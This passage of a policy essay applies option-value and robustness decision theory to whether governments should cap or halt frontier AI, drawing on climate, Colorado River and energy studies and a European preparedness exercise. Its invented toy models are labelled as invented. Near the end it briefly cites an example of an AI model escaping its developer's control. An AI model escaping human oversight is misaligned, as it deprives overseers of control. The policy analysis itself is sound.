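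A government that restricts AI resembles this firm if it has to spend money it cannot recover. It may pay for an inspectorate and compensate the owners of idle data centres, and its citizens lose benefits that nobody can restore later. In its account of option value in cost-benefit analysis, the OECD accepts that both the benefits a policy protects and its costs may be irreversible. It adds that waiting gains nothing if the uncertainty will not shrink in the meantime, a condition that people who recommend delay often forget.

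The two traditions use "option value" for different quantities, which makes their disagreement look deeper than it is. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows how the two quantities are related. The environmental version measures what learning is worth to someone who has preserved the choice. The investment version, developed by Dixit and Pindyck, measures the net advantage of preserving the choice once learning is taken into account. In the land example, the environmental version is the extra 2 from learning the answer, and the investment version also includes any difference between developing and preserving in the first period.

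Pindyck later applied the investment approach to environmental policy, with sunk costs on one side and permanent damage on the other. In his models, greater uncertainty tends to favour waiting, because adopting the policy commits society to its costs over a long period, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. Kolstad's (1996) models of greenhouse gases also favour somewhat less control now. Past emissions constrain a later government only if it would want to push emissions below zero to make up for them, whereas money sunk in pollution equipment is a constraint much sooner. Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that the general conditions economists had used to guarantee Henry's result fail even in a simple model of global warming, so the prospect of learning can justify higher emissions today.

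These are good reasons to doubt that irreversible damage automatically justifies early action. But the features that drive the climate results may be missing from AI. A month's delay in climate policy adds little to a large stock of carbon dioxide, while during a month's delay in AI policy a developer could release a model that nobody can recall. It is still useful to ask, as Kolstad does, whether a later government would want to reverse the damage and be unable to. A harmful model meets that test if its weights are public, but not if it runs only on its developer's servers.

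### When the prospect of learning calls for caution now

The 1974 result is simplest for all-or-nothing choices. The choice between halting frontier AI development and allowing it is roughly of this kind. Setting a cap on training runs is not, because a government can choose any level, and the theory is less tidy for choices of degree.

For those choices, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked when better science in the future justifies more prevention today. In their model, consumption now adds to a stock of pollution whose harm people will understand better later. That understanding will let people adapt to the harm, which makes the future safer and weakens the case for sacrifice today. It will also let them act more boldly, and a smaller stock of pollution leaves them more room to do so.

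Which effect wins depends on people's attitude to risk, described by a utility function $u(c)$, where $c$ is consumption. For a standard family of such functions, learning calls for more caution now only if

$$-\frac{u'''(c)}{u''(c)} > 2\left(-\frac{u''(c)}{u'(c)}\right).$$

The left side measures prudence, the tendency to save more when the future is riskier, and the bracket on the right measures risk aversion. If people's aversion to risking a given percentage of their consumption is a constant $\gamma$, the condition reduces to $\gamma < 1$. Economists usually assume a value of 1 or more, so in this model the prospect of better science often justifies slightly less prevention today. A strict limit on undoing past damage is a separate reason for caution.

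*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* takes a more favourable view of Henry's result, arguing that it holds more widely than economists generally recognise. The result holds whenever information is worth more to a planner who has kept more flexibility. It fails if people are very reluctant to let consumption vary between periods, which in the standard utility functions goes together with a high $\gamma$. Neither paper settles what to do about AI, but both show that "we will know more later" is an incomplete argument for either side.

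Nearly all of this work assumes that the planner has probabilities, which deep uncertainty rules out. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* uses the maximin rule instead and finds broadly similar results, though with important differences in size. The argument about flexibility therefore holds under at least one robustness rule, but the numerical estimates from the earlier work do not carry over.

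An assumption about where information comes from may matter more for AI than any of these. Fisher and Hanemann assume that learning does not depend on whether the planner develops the land. That fits their maize example, because botanists found the plant by searching, and building on its habitat would have destroyed it. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers the opposite case, where only an irreversible commitment produces new information, and shows that the irreversibility effect can then disappear. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms.

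Opponents of a halt can make the same point about AI. If researchers can learn how dangerous advanced systems are only by building them, a halt keeps the option of building them later but leaves everyone as ignorant as before. The force of this objection depends on what the restriction covers. A ban on all large training runs would stop much of the relevant research, while a ban on public release would still let researchers study new models in secure laboratories.

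### Sunstein's principles

Some versions of the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures before the evidence of harm is complete, single out irreversible harm. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that the idea is poorly defined, because time runs in one direction and so every loss is irreversible in some sense. He separates two more useful meanings. One is the loss of option value, which he thinks fits climate change, and the other is the loss of something that no other good can properly replace, such as a species.

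Sunstein's policy proposal comes from an earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), and has two parts. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. He supports the second part partly on theoretical grounds and partly because politicians have an incentive to delay when the costs of a precaution fall now and the benefits arrive long after they have left office.

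One objection is that precautions can do irreversible harm too. Sunstein takes this seriously, having long argued that a broad precautionary principle is paralysing because it forbids both action and inaction. He says regulators should ask whether the protection a precaution offers is worth what is given up for it, including any choices the precaution itself closes off. This test supports some precautions and not others. If a precaution carries its own catastrophic risk, regulators have to compare that risk with the one it is meant to prevent.

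Economists have a different objection, that a maximin planner would give up any amount of ordinary benefit for the smallest improvement in the worst outcome, which looks like infinite risk aversion. Sunstein replies that this description presupposes probabilities. A planner who knows a disaster is extremely unlikely should not behave that way, but one who has no idea how likely it is cannot be accused of overreacting to a small chance. Some economists, following Milton Friedman, deny that such ignorance exists, because one can always infer people's probabilities from the bets they accept. Sunstein thinks a willingness to bet shows nothing about whether people have good grounds for those probabilities.

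The answer about purchases is stronger than the one about maximin because regulators can always ask what an option costs, while the defence of maximin applies only where they know almost nothing about the odds. They also cannot use that defence to decide what to do when both restricting AI and leaving it alone could end in disaster.

### Counting the end states that remain

An older definition of robustness measures flexibility directly. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta (1972), in *Robustness and Optimality as Criteria for Strategic Decisions*, developed it for a company that was choosing factory sites one after another. Such a company has to commit itself to the first site now, but the rest of its programme is only a plan, which it can revise. Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, defines the robustness of a first move as the share of acceptable end states that it leaves within reach:

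$$r_i = \frac{n(S_i)}{n(S)},$$

where $n(S)$ is the number of acceptable end states and $n(S_i)$ is the number still reachable after move $i$. A comment from 1973, *Robustness and Optimality as Criteria for Decisions*, calls this a supplementary criterion for the first decision in a sequence. That is a sensible limit, since the measure ignores what a move costs and how much better one acceptable end state is than another.

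A permanent commitment seems bound to score badly in a robustness analysis. Suppose AI policy could end in one of five states: no special rules, national licensing, international licensing, an international cap on training runs, or a complete halt. The three mildest are acceptable if AI is safe and the three strictest if it is dangerous, so international licensing is acceptable either way.

| First move | End states still reachable | Robustness if AI is safe | Robustness if AI is dangerous |
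|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, and nothing else changes | All five | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wait, and the economy comes to depend on AI | The three milder ones | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Cap that governments can lift | All five | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Permanent cap | The cap only | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

*Invented end states and counts.*

The first row assumes that nothing else changes while the government waits. In the second, businesses come to rely on ever larger models, and no government will agree to a cap or a halt any more. Waiting then leaves one acceptable end state if AI is dangerous, the same number as a permanent cap. Frelinger and Mueller's advice to maximise long-term options on AI therefore does not by itself imply that a government should wait. The government also has to work out which options will disappear while it waits.

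The permanent cap still has the lowest robustness overall. But the measure counts only good end states, and a commitment can also be valuable for the bad ones it closes. Rizakou (1995), in *Scenario-Robustness Methodology*, a thesis that applied the approach to planning HIV and AIDS services, combines robustness with "debility", the share of unacceptable end states that a move leaves within reach. Each move receives the score

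$$\alpha\,\bar r_i - (1-\alpha)\,\bar\delta_i,$$

where $\bar r_i$ is its average robustness across the futures, $\bar\delta_i$ is its average debility, and $\alpha$ is the weight the planner gives to keeping good end states open.

The liftable cap keeps every good and bad end state open, so its average robustness and average debility are both 1. Waiting while the economy comes to depend on AI has an average robustness of two thirds and an average debility of one half. For the permanent cap, the averages are one sixth and one quarter. The liftable cap scores highest if $\alpha$ is above 0.6, waiting if it is between one third and 0.6, and the permanent cap if it is below one third. Even under a method designed to preserve flexibility, a planner who worries mainly that a future government will make a terrible mistake may therefore prefer the permanent cap, which that government could not lift.

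Rizakou acknowledges that averaging across futures treats them as equally likely. Counting end states also adds hidden weights of the kind that *Tough enough* discusses for scenarios. The count helps identify which choices a move closes off, but it is a poor measure of how much each one matters.

### A two-period model

Comparing losses can help decide between the options when the count cannot. Suppose AI is dangerous with probability $p$. A government can impose a reversible restriction, impose a permanent one, or wait. If it waits and AI is dangerous, a clear warning arrives in time with probability $w$, and the government then imposes the restriction.

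All the numbers are invented. A restriction that stays in force costs 20, whether or not AI is dangerous. One that the government lifts after learning that AI is safe costs 8. An AI disaster costs 100, and waiting costs nothing if AI is safe. The expected losses are:

$$\text{Liftable restriction: } 20p + 8(1-p)$$

$$\text{Permanent restriction: } 20$$

$$\text{Waiting: } p\,\big(20w + 100(1-w)\big)$$

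The liftable restriction has a smaller expected loss than waiting when $p > 8/(88-80w)$, and the permanent one when $p > 20/(100-80w)$.

| Chance of a timely warning ($w$) | Liftable restriction beats waiting when $p$ exceeds | Permanent restriction beats waiting when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

With a 90 per cent chance of a timely warning, the government should wait unless AI is more likely than not to be dangerous. With a 50 per cent chance, a one-in-six chance of danger is enough to justify the restriction, which can later be lifted. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is may therefore disagree about whether to act if only one of them expects a timely warning. Resolving that disagreement requires evidence about how often warnings come early enough, which a general preference for flexibility does not provide.

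The model includes both irreversibilities. Being able to lift a restriction reduces its expected loss by $12(1-p)$ compared with a permanent one, and being able to impose one after a warning reduces the expected loss from waiting by $80pw$. If $p$ is 0.3 and $w$ is 0.5, these reductions are 8.4 and 12. Waiting benefits more from its option, but its expected loss is still higher, at 18 against 11.6 for the liftable restriction, because the disaster it risks is so large.

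A government that refuses to put numbers on $p$ and $w$ can use minimax regret instead. There are three cases: AI is safe, AI is dangerous and a warning comes, or AI is dangerous and no warning comes. In that order, the regrets are 0, 0 and 80 for waiting, 8, 0 and 0 for the liftable restriction, and 20, 0 and 0 for the permanent one. The liftable restriction has the smallest maximum regret, and if it were unavailable, the permanent one would. So a robustness rule can rank an irreversible policy above a reversible delay.

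But it would not choose the permanent restriction over the liftable one. The two are equally good if AI is dangerous, and the liftable one is better if AI is safe, so it dominates. Anyone who proposes a permanent restriction needs a reason why a liftable one would not be enough.

### What the model leaves out

One such reason is that a restriction which governments can lift may not last. Suppose that, when AI is dangerous, the liftable restriction collapses with probability $q$ and the disaster follows. The permanent restriction then has the smaller expected loss if

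$$q > 0.15\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If the chance of danger is 50 per cent, a 15 per cent chance of collapse is enough. If the chance of danger is 20 per cent, the chance of collapse has to exceed 60 per cent. These figures assume that the permanent restriction never fails, which favours the restriction, since governments also break commitments they have called permanent.

The opposite failure is a temporary restriction that nobody lifts. Officials may keep it to protect their agency, or the restriction may prevent the research that would have shown AI to be safe, as Charlier's argument suggests. If the restriction has an even chance of staying in force in a world where AI is safe, its expected loss there rises from 8 to 14. With $w$ at 0.5, the restriction then beats waiting only if the chance of danger exceeds 26 per cent, up from 17.

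The line between liftable and permanent is also too sharp. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree: how far the effects of an action would fade by themselves, and how far people could reverse them if they tried. It adds that delay may gradually reduce the benefits of an action or miss the moment for it. The model allows for a missed moment through $w$, but not for a restriction that becomes a little harder to impose every year. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would make waiting less attractive in a safe world, and the possibility that other countries continue anyway.

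The assumption that most favours the permanent restriction is that it never costs more than 20. Any restriction does some permanent harm, even if it is later lifted. People go without benefits, and a worldwide ban might also require surveillance powers that outlast their purpose, or leave the few exempt organisations with power that nobody could later take away. If the permanent restriction cost 80 in a safe world instead of 20, it would beat waiting only when the chance of danger exceeded 50 per cent with no chance of a warning, 67 per cent with a 50 per cent chance of one, and 91 per cent with a 90 per cent chance. Its largest regret would be 80, the same as for waiting, and at any higher cost minimax regret would favour waiting.

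## What robustness studies outside AI have recommended

A drastic policy can rank first under several decision rules, and the theory of option value does not rule one out. Critics can still object that robust planning leads to modest measures in practice. Analysts have applied these methods to climate, water and energy for about thirty years, and most of the plans they recommend do start moderately and adjust later. But one prominent climate study reached a drastic conclusion, and comparing it with the others helps explain when that can happen.

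### Two early climate studies

In *When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits* (1996), Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes linked a climate model to an economic one. The futures they considered included abrupt climate changes and technological breakthroughs that made cutting emissions far cheaper. They compared two fixed policies, "Do-a-Little" and "Emissions-Stabilization", with a third that changed course in response to observations of the climate and the economy. Each fixed policy did well when the forecast behind it was right but could fail severely when it was wrong. The adaptive policy avoided large errors.

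Both the timid policy and the ambitious one were flawed because they relied on a forecast. Lempert and his co-authors say the adaptive policy's success is unsurprising. A plan that can switch to either alternative once the facts are known should beat both, unless the facts become known too late or changing course is expensive.

The 1,611 futures mentioned earlier come from *Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000). Robalino and Lempert simulated energy users choosing among high-emission technologies such as coal, medium-emission ones such as gas, and low-emission ones such as renewables. The users had different priorities, learned from one another's experience, and could make a technology cheaper by adopting it. The model had over 40 parameters. A search algorithm produced the futures by looking for combinations of parameter values that matched the energy mix and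 emissions of 1995. In these combinations, no new technology could grow from 1 to 50 per cent of the market in less than 20 years.

They then compared a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and a combination of the two. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon (about $27 per ton of carbon dioxide) and rose by 5 per cent a year, but returned to its starting level if the world economy stopped growing. The subsidy began at 40 per cent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended permanently if the technology passed half of the market or had not reached a fifth after 15 years.

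Combining the tax with the subsidy did best where early adopters brought large benefits to others, by lowering costs or by showing how well the technology worked. Elsewhere the tax alone was the most efficient policy. Policymakers needed to see only about a one-in-three chance that these benefits mattered to prefer the combination. Robalino and Lempert found no case in which the subsidy alone was a viable response to climate change.

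That last result counts against the critic's view, because the analysis rejected subsidies alone, the mildest policy, and kept the tax in every case. Subsidies were the politically easy option, and the Clinton administration's plan at the time began with voluntary action and tax credits. But the result is not an example of a drastic recommendation, since the strongest option considered was a moderate tax with an escape clause.

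*Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change*, an editorial essay from 2000, describes a way of working that tends to produce mixed strategies. An analyst who sees that strategy A beats strategy B in some futures and loses in others may guess that a blend would do reasonably well in all of them, and can then test it. This works when the blend shares the strengths of both. A carbon tax at half the rate still cuts emissions, but a cap on AI training that covers only half of the leading developers may achieve much less than half of what a full cap would.

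Hedging in the essay's sense need not be moderate, however. It includes any action that reduces vulnerability or makes it easier to respond to surprises, such as a military commander's insistence on overwhelming numerical superiority because battles are unpredictable. The essay also objects that studies based on best-guess probabilities often recommend only slightly deeper emissions cuts as insurance against catastrophe, a result that depends heavily on guesses about the catastrophe's severity and likelihood.

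### The climate study that called for immediate action

In *Robust abatement pathways to tolerable climate futures require immediate global action* (2019), Lamontagne, Reed and colleagues used an improved version of DICE, a model that links the climate and the world economy. They simulated 5.2 million futures, varying how quickly the world cuts its emissions, along with uncertain inputs such as population growth, the cost of carbon-free technology and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide.

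*Study finds global action needed to ensure acceptable climate futures* (Tutella, 2019), a report for Pennsylvania State University, gives the team's definition of "tolerable". Warming at the end of the century must be at most 2 degrees Celsius, the cost of cutting emissions must stay below 3 per cent of gross world product, and the damage from climate change below 2 per cent, both in present values. Few of the simulated futures met all three conditions.

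The argument for action rests on the finding that, despite all the uncertainty about the economy and the climate, the rate at which the world increased its emissions cuts was the main influence on long-term warming. A shortage of tolerable futures would not justify action by itself, because if nothing people did made a difference, every policy would be equally hopeless.

Timing matters because carbon dioxide accumulates. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the world can emit only $B$ more years' worth of carbon dioxide at today's rate without passing its limit. It waits $d$ years and then cuts emissions in a straight line to zero. A straight-line decline over $T$ years emits as much as $T/2$ years at the full rate, so the time available for the decline is

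$$T = 2\,(B-d).$$

If $B$ is 15, a world that starts now has 30 years to reach zero. After a five-year delay it has 20 years, and after ten years it has 10. Each year of delay shortens the transition by two years. If factories and power stations need at least 25 years to change over, the world can wait at most two and a half years. If the climate is more sensitive, so that $B$ is 10, even a world that starts now has only 20 years, which is too few.

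Delay does the same kind of harm in Lamontagne and colleagues' much more detailed model. The pathways to a tolerable future are narrowing quickly in it even under optimistic assumptions about climate sensitivity, and Tufts University's *Few pathways to an acceptable climate future without immediate action* (2019) adds that in some scenarios it may already be too late to reach one.

Lamontagne and colleagues write that aggressive early cuts would also be very costly and would do little about warming in the near term, so the people who pay for them would see few of the benefits. According to the charge, a robustness analysis can never favour this kind of option.

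The deadline is less certain than the direction, because it depends on how sensitive the climate is and how large a chance of failure people will accept. Tufts University describes one pathway as making energy production carbon-neutral by 2030 and hoping that climate sensitivity turns out to be fairly low. Future Hindsight's *Achieving Tolerable Climate*, the notes to a podcast episode with Lamontagne, gives the same date for at least a 50 per cent chance of a tolerable outcome. Tutella mentions only "a few decades".

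A figure such as 50 per cent also depends on assumptions about how likely the uncertain inputs are. Lamontagne and colleagues partly address this by calculating the pathways separately for different climate sensitivities, so readers who disagree about sensitivity can look up the result for the value they think is right.

The definition of "tolerable" is a value judgment, although the researchers found that their conclusions held under a broad range of alternative definitions. The definition does not favor drastic action, since a policy that prevented warming at ruinous expense would exceed its limit on costs.

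Klaus Keller, a co-author, said of the study in Tutella's report, "It does not prescribe actions". He described it as a map from what people do, or fail to do, to outcomes they may or may not find acceptable. Lempert and colleagues likewise wrote in 2006 that RDM "does not determine the best strategy", a remark that *Tough enough* quotes.

Keller's distinction is fair, but the charge still fails. He also said that uncertainty was no excuse for inaction and compared action to buying insurance. For people who accept the threshold, the map is a strong reason for rapid cuts. A modest recommendation from such an analysis would also depend on a value judgment.

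### What changes when the plan can adapt

The 2019 comparison did not settle whether an adaptive policy would have made the drastic one unnecessary. Marangoni, Lamontagne and colleagues tested this with a related model in *Adaptive mitigation strategies hedge against extreme climate futures* (2021). They compared fixed schedules of emissions cuts with rules that set the cuts according to the temperature and how fast it was rising. For each type, an algorithm used five million model runs to search for strategies in which doing better on one goal would mean doing worse on another. The goals were high overall economic welfare, little warming above 2 degrees, low climate damage and low spending on cuts.

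The adaptive rules usually performed better. Under less favourable assumptions about the climate and the damage from warming, adaptation avoided losses of up to 10 per cent of today's consumption. It also saved money where the climate proved less sensitive. These results support the usual preference for flexibility.

But the advantage nearly disappeared at the extremes. The strategy that minimised warming hardly differed from a fixed schedule, because it cut emissions as fast as the model allowed regardless of observed temperatures.

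Marangoni and colleagues found that the best strategy depended on the goal. The strategy that maximised economic welfare cut emissions moderately, and median warming peaked at 3.8 degrees. The strategy that minimised warming kept the peak to 2.4 degrees but cost the most. Both analyses used the same model and uncertainties, so the choice of goal alone explains why one recommendation was moderate and the other drastic.

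Their adaptive rules also show that a plan can respond to new information without being reversible. The rules could speed up, slow down or pause the transition, but not reverse it. The model did not let the world relax its cuts until the energy system was carbon-neutral, because spending on the transition consists of long-term investments.

Another constraint was that cuts could deepen by at most four percentage points a year, so the energy system could not become carbon-neutral before about 2040. This ruled out the earlier study's 2030 pathway, and even the greatest possible effort overshot 2 degrees in the median case. A pass-or-fail rule set at 2 degrees would count both this result and the more than 6 degrees of warming that the model produced without a climate policy as failures, while a rule based on regret would distinguish between them.

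Both studies treat the worldwide rate of cuts as humanity's choice. They do not model a treaty, a country that stays outside it or a government that cheats. Marangoni and colleagues acknowledge that the global level is hard to enforce from above and will probably emerge from what individual states do. The drastic result is therefore much less useful for judging whether a binding agreement would work than for deciding what the world should do.

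Molina-Perez (2016) came closer to that question in an RDM study of international climate finance. The study compared seven mixes of carbon taxes and subsidies under every pairing of twelve possible climate responses with 300 combinations of technological assumptions. Two of the mixes had advanced and emerging economies act separately, and five involved some cooperation between them. No single mix was robust across all the futures. Molina-Perez proposed starting with separate carbon taxes and moving to more comprehensive policies as conditions require. In most of the cases where clean technology spread poorly to emerging economies, no mix met both the climate target and the limit on costs.

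### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in the United States. In 2010 seven states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation began a study of whether the river could meet demand until 2060, and they used RDM to find the conditions under which their plans would fail. They combined streamflow records, evidence about ancient climates and climate projections with different assumptions about demand and dam operations. They then ran the resulting 23,508 futures through the Bureau's planning model.

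The analysis set clear thresholds for success and failure, one of which was keeping the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above an elevation of 1,000 feet. Under existing management, the river's lower basin was in danger if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and the average fell below 13 million during an eight-year drought. The analysts noted that such conditions had occurred before.

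The participants put together four portfolios of measures such as desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation. One emphasised reliable supply, another emphasised the environment, a third included every measure from those two, and the fourth included only the measures they had in common. In each simulated year, the simulation added a portfolio's next measure if the reservoirs or recent flows had fallen below set levels. The common portfolio kept costs down but could do less to prevent shortages. The inclusive portfolio could prevent the most shortages, but it risked the highest costs and contained measures that some participants might not accept.

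Bloom's follow-on analysis in 2015 added two fixed strategies for comparison. Current management had high regret in dry futures, and the drastic option, carrying out every measure regardless of conditions, had high regret in wet ones. Plans that added measures gradually as conditions worsened did better than either over the whole range, although none removed regret completely.

It lost because water managers can tolerate the consequences of waiting. A low reservoir is easy to see, and each new plant or conservation scheme helps even without the others. If the managers had needed to choose once and for all between building everything and building nothing, the result could have been different.

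Learning was still slow. In one of Bloom's examples, a planner initially gives a severe decline in flows a 25 per cent chance, and the severe decline happens. By 2040 the planner has ruled out every future without a decline but is not yet sure whether the decline is severe.

The basin went ahead with the low-regret measures, which fits the critic's account. But the analysis also showed that if severe decline was about 30 per cent likely, all four portfolios would probably be insufficient, and the region would need more transformative options that the study had not tested, such as water markets, new pricing and new technologies.

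### Nuclear power and electricity networks

Power stations are a harder test of whether robustness analysis can recommend commitment, because most of the money spent on a half-finished reactor can't be recovered. *Modeling Robust Energy Systems Considering Weather Uncertainty and Nuclear Power Failures* (2025) compares three models of how much capacity northern Europe should build: one that assumes a single set of conditions, one that allows for uncertain weather, and one that also allows for unplanned reactor outages.

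When the model allowed for reactor failures, its plan included slightly more reactors. Planning for outages as well as bad weather eliminated a shortfall of 6 gigawatt-hours that remained under normal conditions when the plan allowed only for the weather. The projected cost of the more resilient system was 6 per cent above the estimate from the simplest model. The change in nuclear investment was too small to be a drastic recommendation, but it shows that planning for failure can increase an irreversible commitment.

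*Probabilistic Identification of Technology Tipping Points in Deeply Decarbonised Energy Systems* (2026), which analyses Great Britain, gives no general answer about nuclear power. Its scenarios fall into two groups, one with nuclear output of up to about 400 terawatt-hours and the other with little or none. The split depends largely on construction costs, financing and competition from other technologies. This result does not show that a commitment to nuclear power would be robust, but it does not show that a moderate programme would be a safe compromise either, since few of the scenarios appear to lie in the middle.

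The same paper calls Germany's exit from coal highly robust because coal use declines in almost every scenario. It declines because the model includes the German law that requires the exit by 2038. "Robust" here means that the outcome varies little between scenarios. A binding commitment can reduce that variation simply by removing alternatives, so this kind of robustness does not show that the law was the best choice.

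Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) has used minimax regret, which it calls Least Worst Regret, when deciding on investments in the electricity network. These are large physical commitments, so planners already use a robustness rule for decisions that are hard to reverse. NESO now doubts that the rule suits the long-term network plan it will be responsible for. It has proposed a replacement based on robust Bayesian analysis, which uses a range of probabilities rather than none, and expects this to give better value for money and a clearer view of the decision.

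### Three conditions, and which of them AI policy has

The drastic climate result depended on a usable model, an agreed threshold for failure and limited time to act. The other studies help show what each contributed. The Colorado planners had a trusted model and a precise threshold, but they could add measures as the reservoir fell, and a gradual plan performed best. Marangoni and colleagues had a model in which delay did lasting harm, but the recommendation still became moderate when the goal was economic welfare instead of limiting warming. Without a model, nobody could have shown that delay was closing off pathways. This pattern is plausible, but only one of the cases is clearly drastic, so it may not hold generally.

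AI policy has no model as well established as DICE or the Bureau of Reclamation's river simulation. A crude model might be enough, since Robalino and Lempert call their own highly stylised and used it only to compare policies. But they could discard any set of assumptions that failed to reproduce the energy market of 1995, and we have no comparable record of AI catastrophes for checking a model of how a cap would prevent one. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that AI harms often lack clear boundaries, and gives the example of a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself. He argues that arrangements for AI have to work while people are still deeply uncertain about how failures would happen.

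The threshold is partly in place. Nearly everyone would count human extinction as failure, but a planner needs a measurable threshold well short of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set capability levels in their safety policies that require stronger safeguards, and have committed to withholding a model if those safeguards are missing. But each company sets its own levels, and Mengesha points out that developers and governments still disagree about what risk is unacceptable. There is also no accepted limit on the benefits society should give up for safety, which would be the equivalent of the 3 per cent limit on costs in the climate study.

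Disagreement about the threshold could hurt an agreement as well as the analysis. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute jointly to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they did not know where the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes, because each expected the others to contribute less.

AI policy comes closest to meeting the condition of a closing window. Developers cannot recall published model weights, businesses may come to depend on systems that governments later want to restrict, and Mengesha expects more severe failures with less time to respond. In climate policy, however, analysts can estimate how fast the window is closing from accumulated emissions and the time needed to replace power stations. For AI, the estimate depends on disputed forecasts of technical progress and guesses about what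 governments will still be willing to do.

In the climate calculations, each year of delay makes the task harder, but strict action on AI might become more politically feasible with time. Mengesha reports that many researchers expect governments to accept stricter and more expensive measures only after harmful incidents or near misses. If they are right, a treaty that is impossible today could become possible after a serious accident. Waiting for such an accident makes sense only if the world can recover from it and still has time to act.

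## What robustness exercises on AI have recommended

AI policy has no established simulation model, so people looking for robust AI policies have relied on written scenarios, crisis games and their own judgement. Most of what they recommend is preparation, such as hiring experts, testing models and planning for emergencies. None of the main exercises recommends halting or capping AI development. Critics of robust planning would predict this result, but recommendations can also be modest because the organisers never considered drastic measures, or dropped them for reasons other than poor results.

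### Twenty measures for five futures

The most systematic exercise comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. CFG's *AI Preparedness* recommends twenty policies to EU institutions and national governments, and presents each as performing well in all five of these scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows, Europe narrows the gap, and models that anyone can download spread, along with their misuse. |
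| Big AI | Progress continues at its current pace, and a few dominant firms control the best systems. |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete over AI, and safety comes second. |
| Diplomacy | An AI incident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, brings governments to negotiate standards and possibly pauses in development. |
| Takeoff | AI systems fully automate AI research, so progress compounds. |

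CFG began with over forty candidate measures. Most came from its work on the scenarios and from an earlier report on Europe's position in the event of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people. Seven CFG team members then each assessed every measure independently.

The evaluators scored each measure from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability (how favourable the political conditions are) and difficulty of implementation. For robustness, they noted the scenarios in which a measure would be particularly valuable and any in which it could be counterproductive, rather than giving a numerical score. They also stated how confident they were in recommending each measure, and each evaluator picked a top ten from the whole list.

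CFG kept the twenty measures that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many top-ten votes. Each measure also had to be concrete enough to carry out and had to fit with the rest of the package.

Some of the surviving recommendations are large commitments. One is a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory modelled on the European centre for particle physics, with enough computing power to work at the frontier. CFG insists on this scale because smaller, scattered efforts have repeatedly failed to produce significant results. Another is a unified capital market, which would require 27 countries to harmonise their insolvency laws and financial supervision. A third would reduce Europe's dependence on others for energy, materials and security, though CFG warns that this will probably keep European prices higher than American or Chinese ones.

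So the exercise did not select only what was cheap and easy to undo. But these are commitments to build things, and none of the twenty would stop a company from developing a more powerful model. One of CFG's reasons for recommending research on making models harder to misuse is that it would reduce the pressure for restrictive rules.

CFG also warns governments against picking single items from the package, because the measures depend on one another. The laboratory, for instance, needs the data centres that another measure would provide. But the evaluators scored the measures one at a time, and CFG acknowledges that its framework does not capture how they interact. The package could therefore fail if governments carry out only half of it, even if each measure is robust on its own.

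### How drastic measures could drop out early

CFG could have dropped a halt or a strict cap before anyone judged its robustness. It names the twenty measures it kept but not the ones it dropped, so a reader cannot tell whether either was ever a candidate. A pause appears in the exercise, but as an event in the Diplomacy scenario. That is sensible in advice to Europe, which cannot halt American or Chinese development by itself, but it also means that the evaluators did not need to compare a pause with anything else.

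If a halt was on the list, it would have had trouble meeting two of the entry requirements. No existing body could carry out a worldwide halt, which makes it hard to describe as a concrete measure. It would also conflict with the package's other measures, which include more data centres and more investment in AI companies.

CFG also puts robust, tractable measures ahead of those that are highly specific to one scenario or politically challenging, and it acknowledges that its list may omit important measures that face prohibitive political barriers. This is reasonable for an adviser with limited time. But a measure that governments are unlikely to adopt could still be robust, because robustness concerns how well a measure would work if adopted. The absence of a halt from CFG's list is therefore not evidence that a halt is not robust.

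The filter allowed exceptions. Three of the twenty measures have the lowest rating for tractability: the capital market, the reduction in foreign dependence, and a plan to protect tax revenue if AI displaces workers. CFG also flagged a measure as potentially controversial when three or more evaluators saw significant downsides in particular scenarios, or thought its value depended heavily on how the future turned out. It did not reject measures because of this flag.

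The top-ten votes would not necessarily have eliminated a drastic measure either. Seven evaluators cast ten votes each, so the twenty measures that survived averaged at most 3.5 votes each. A halt that three evaluators considered essential would have come close to that average.

The halt would probably have done worse on confidence. Suppose seven evaluators rate their confidence in each option out of 5, a scale invented for this example. Three expect dangerous AI and give the halt a 5, while the other four expect safe AI and give it a 1. The halt averages 2.7, which is lower than a training course for officials that all seven rate at 3. It ranks lower because most of the evaluators expect safe AI, but robustness analysis is supposed to avoid relying on which forecast the majority holds.

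Asking whether measures are robust could itself favour modest ones. CFG's published notes rate the twenty measures from "critical" to "less urgent" in each scenario and never describe one as harmful overall. These ratings compare having a measure with not having it. As in the invented table earlier, that comparison hides how far building capacity falls short of a cap when AI is dangerous. An evaluator who looks for scenarios where a measure is counterproductive will object to the cap in both mild futures but see little wrong with building capacity.

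Recommendations also depend on the goal. CFG judges measures by whether they strengthen Europe's strategic position, so it calls zones for fast data centre construction "critical" in both Arms Race and Takeoff. Someone who mainly wants to prevent AI from escaping human control might count extra computing power in an arms race as a serious downside. In Marangoni and colleagues' climate study, changing the goal alone turned a moderate recommendation into a drastic one.

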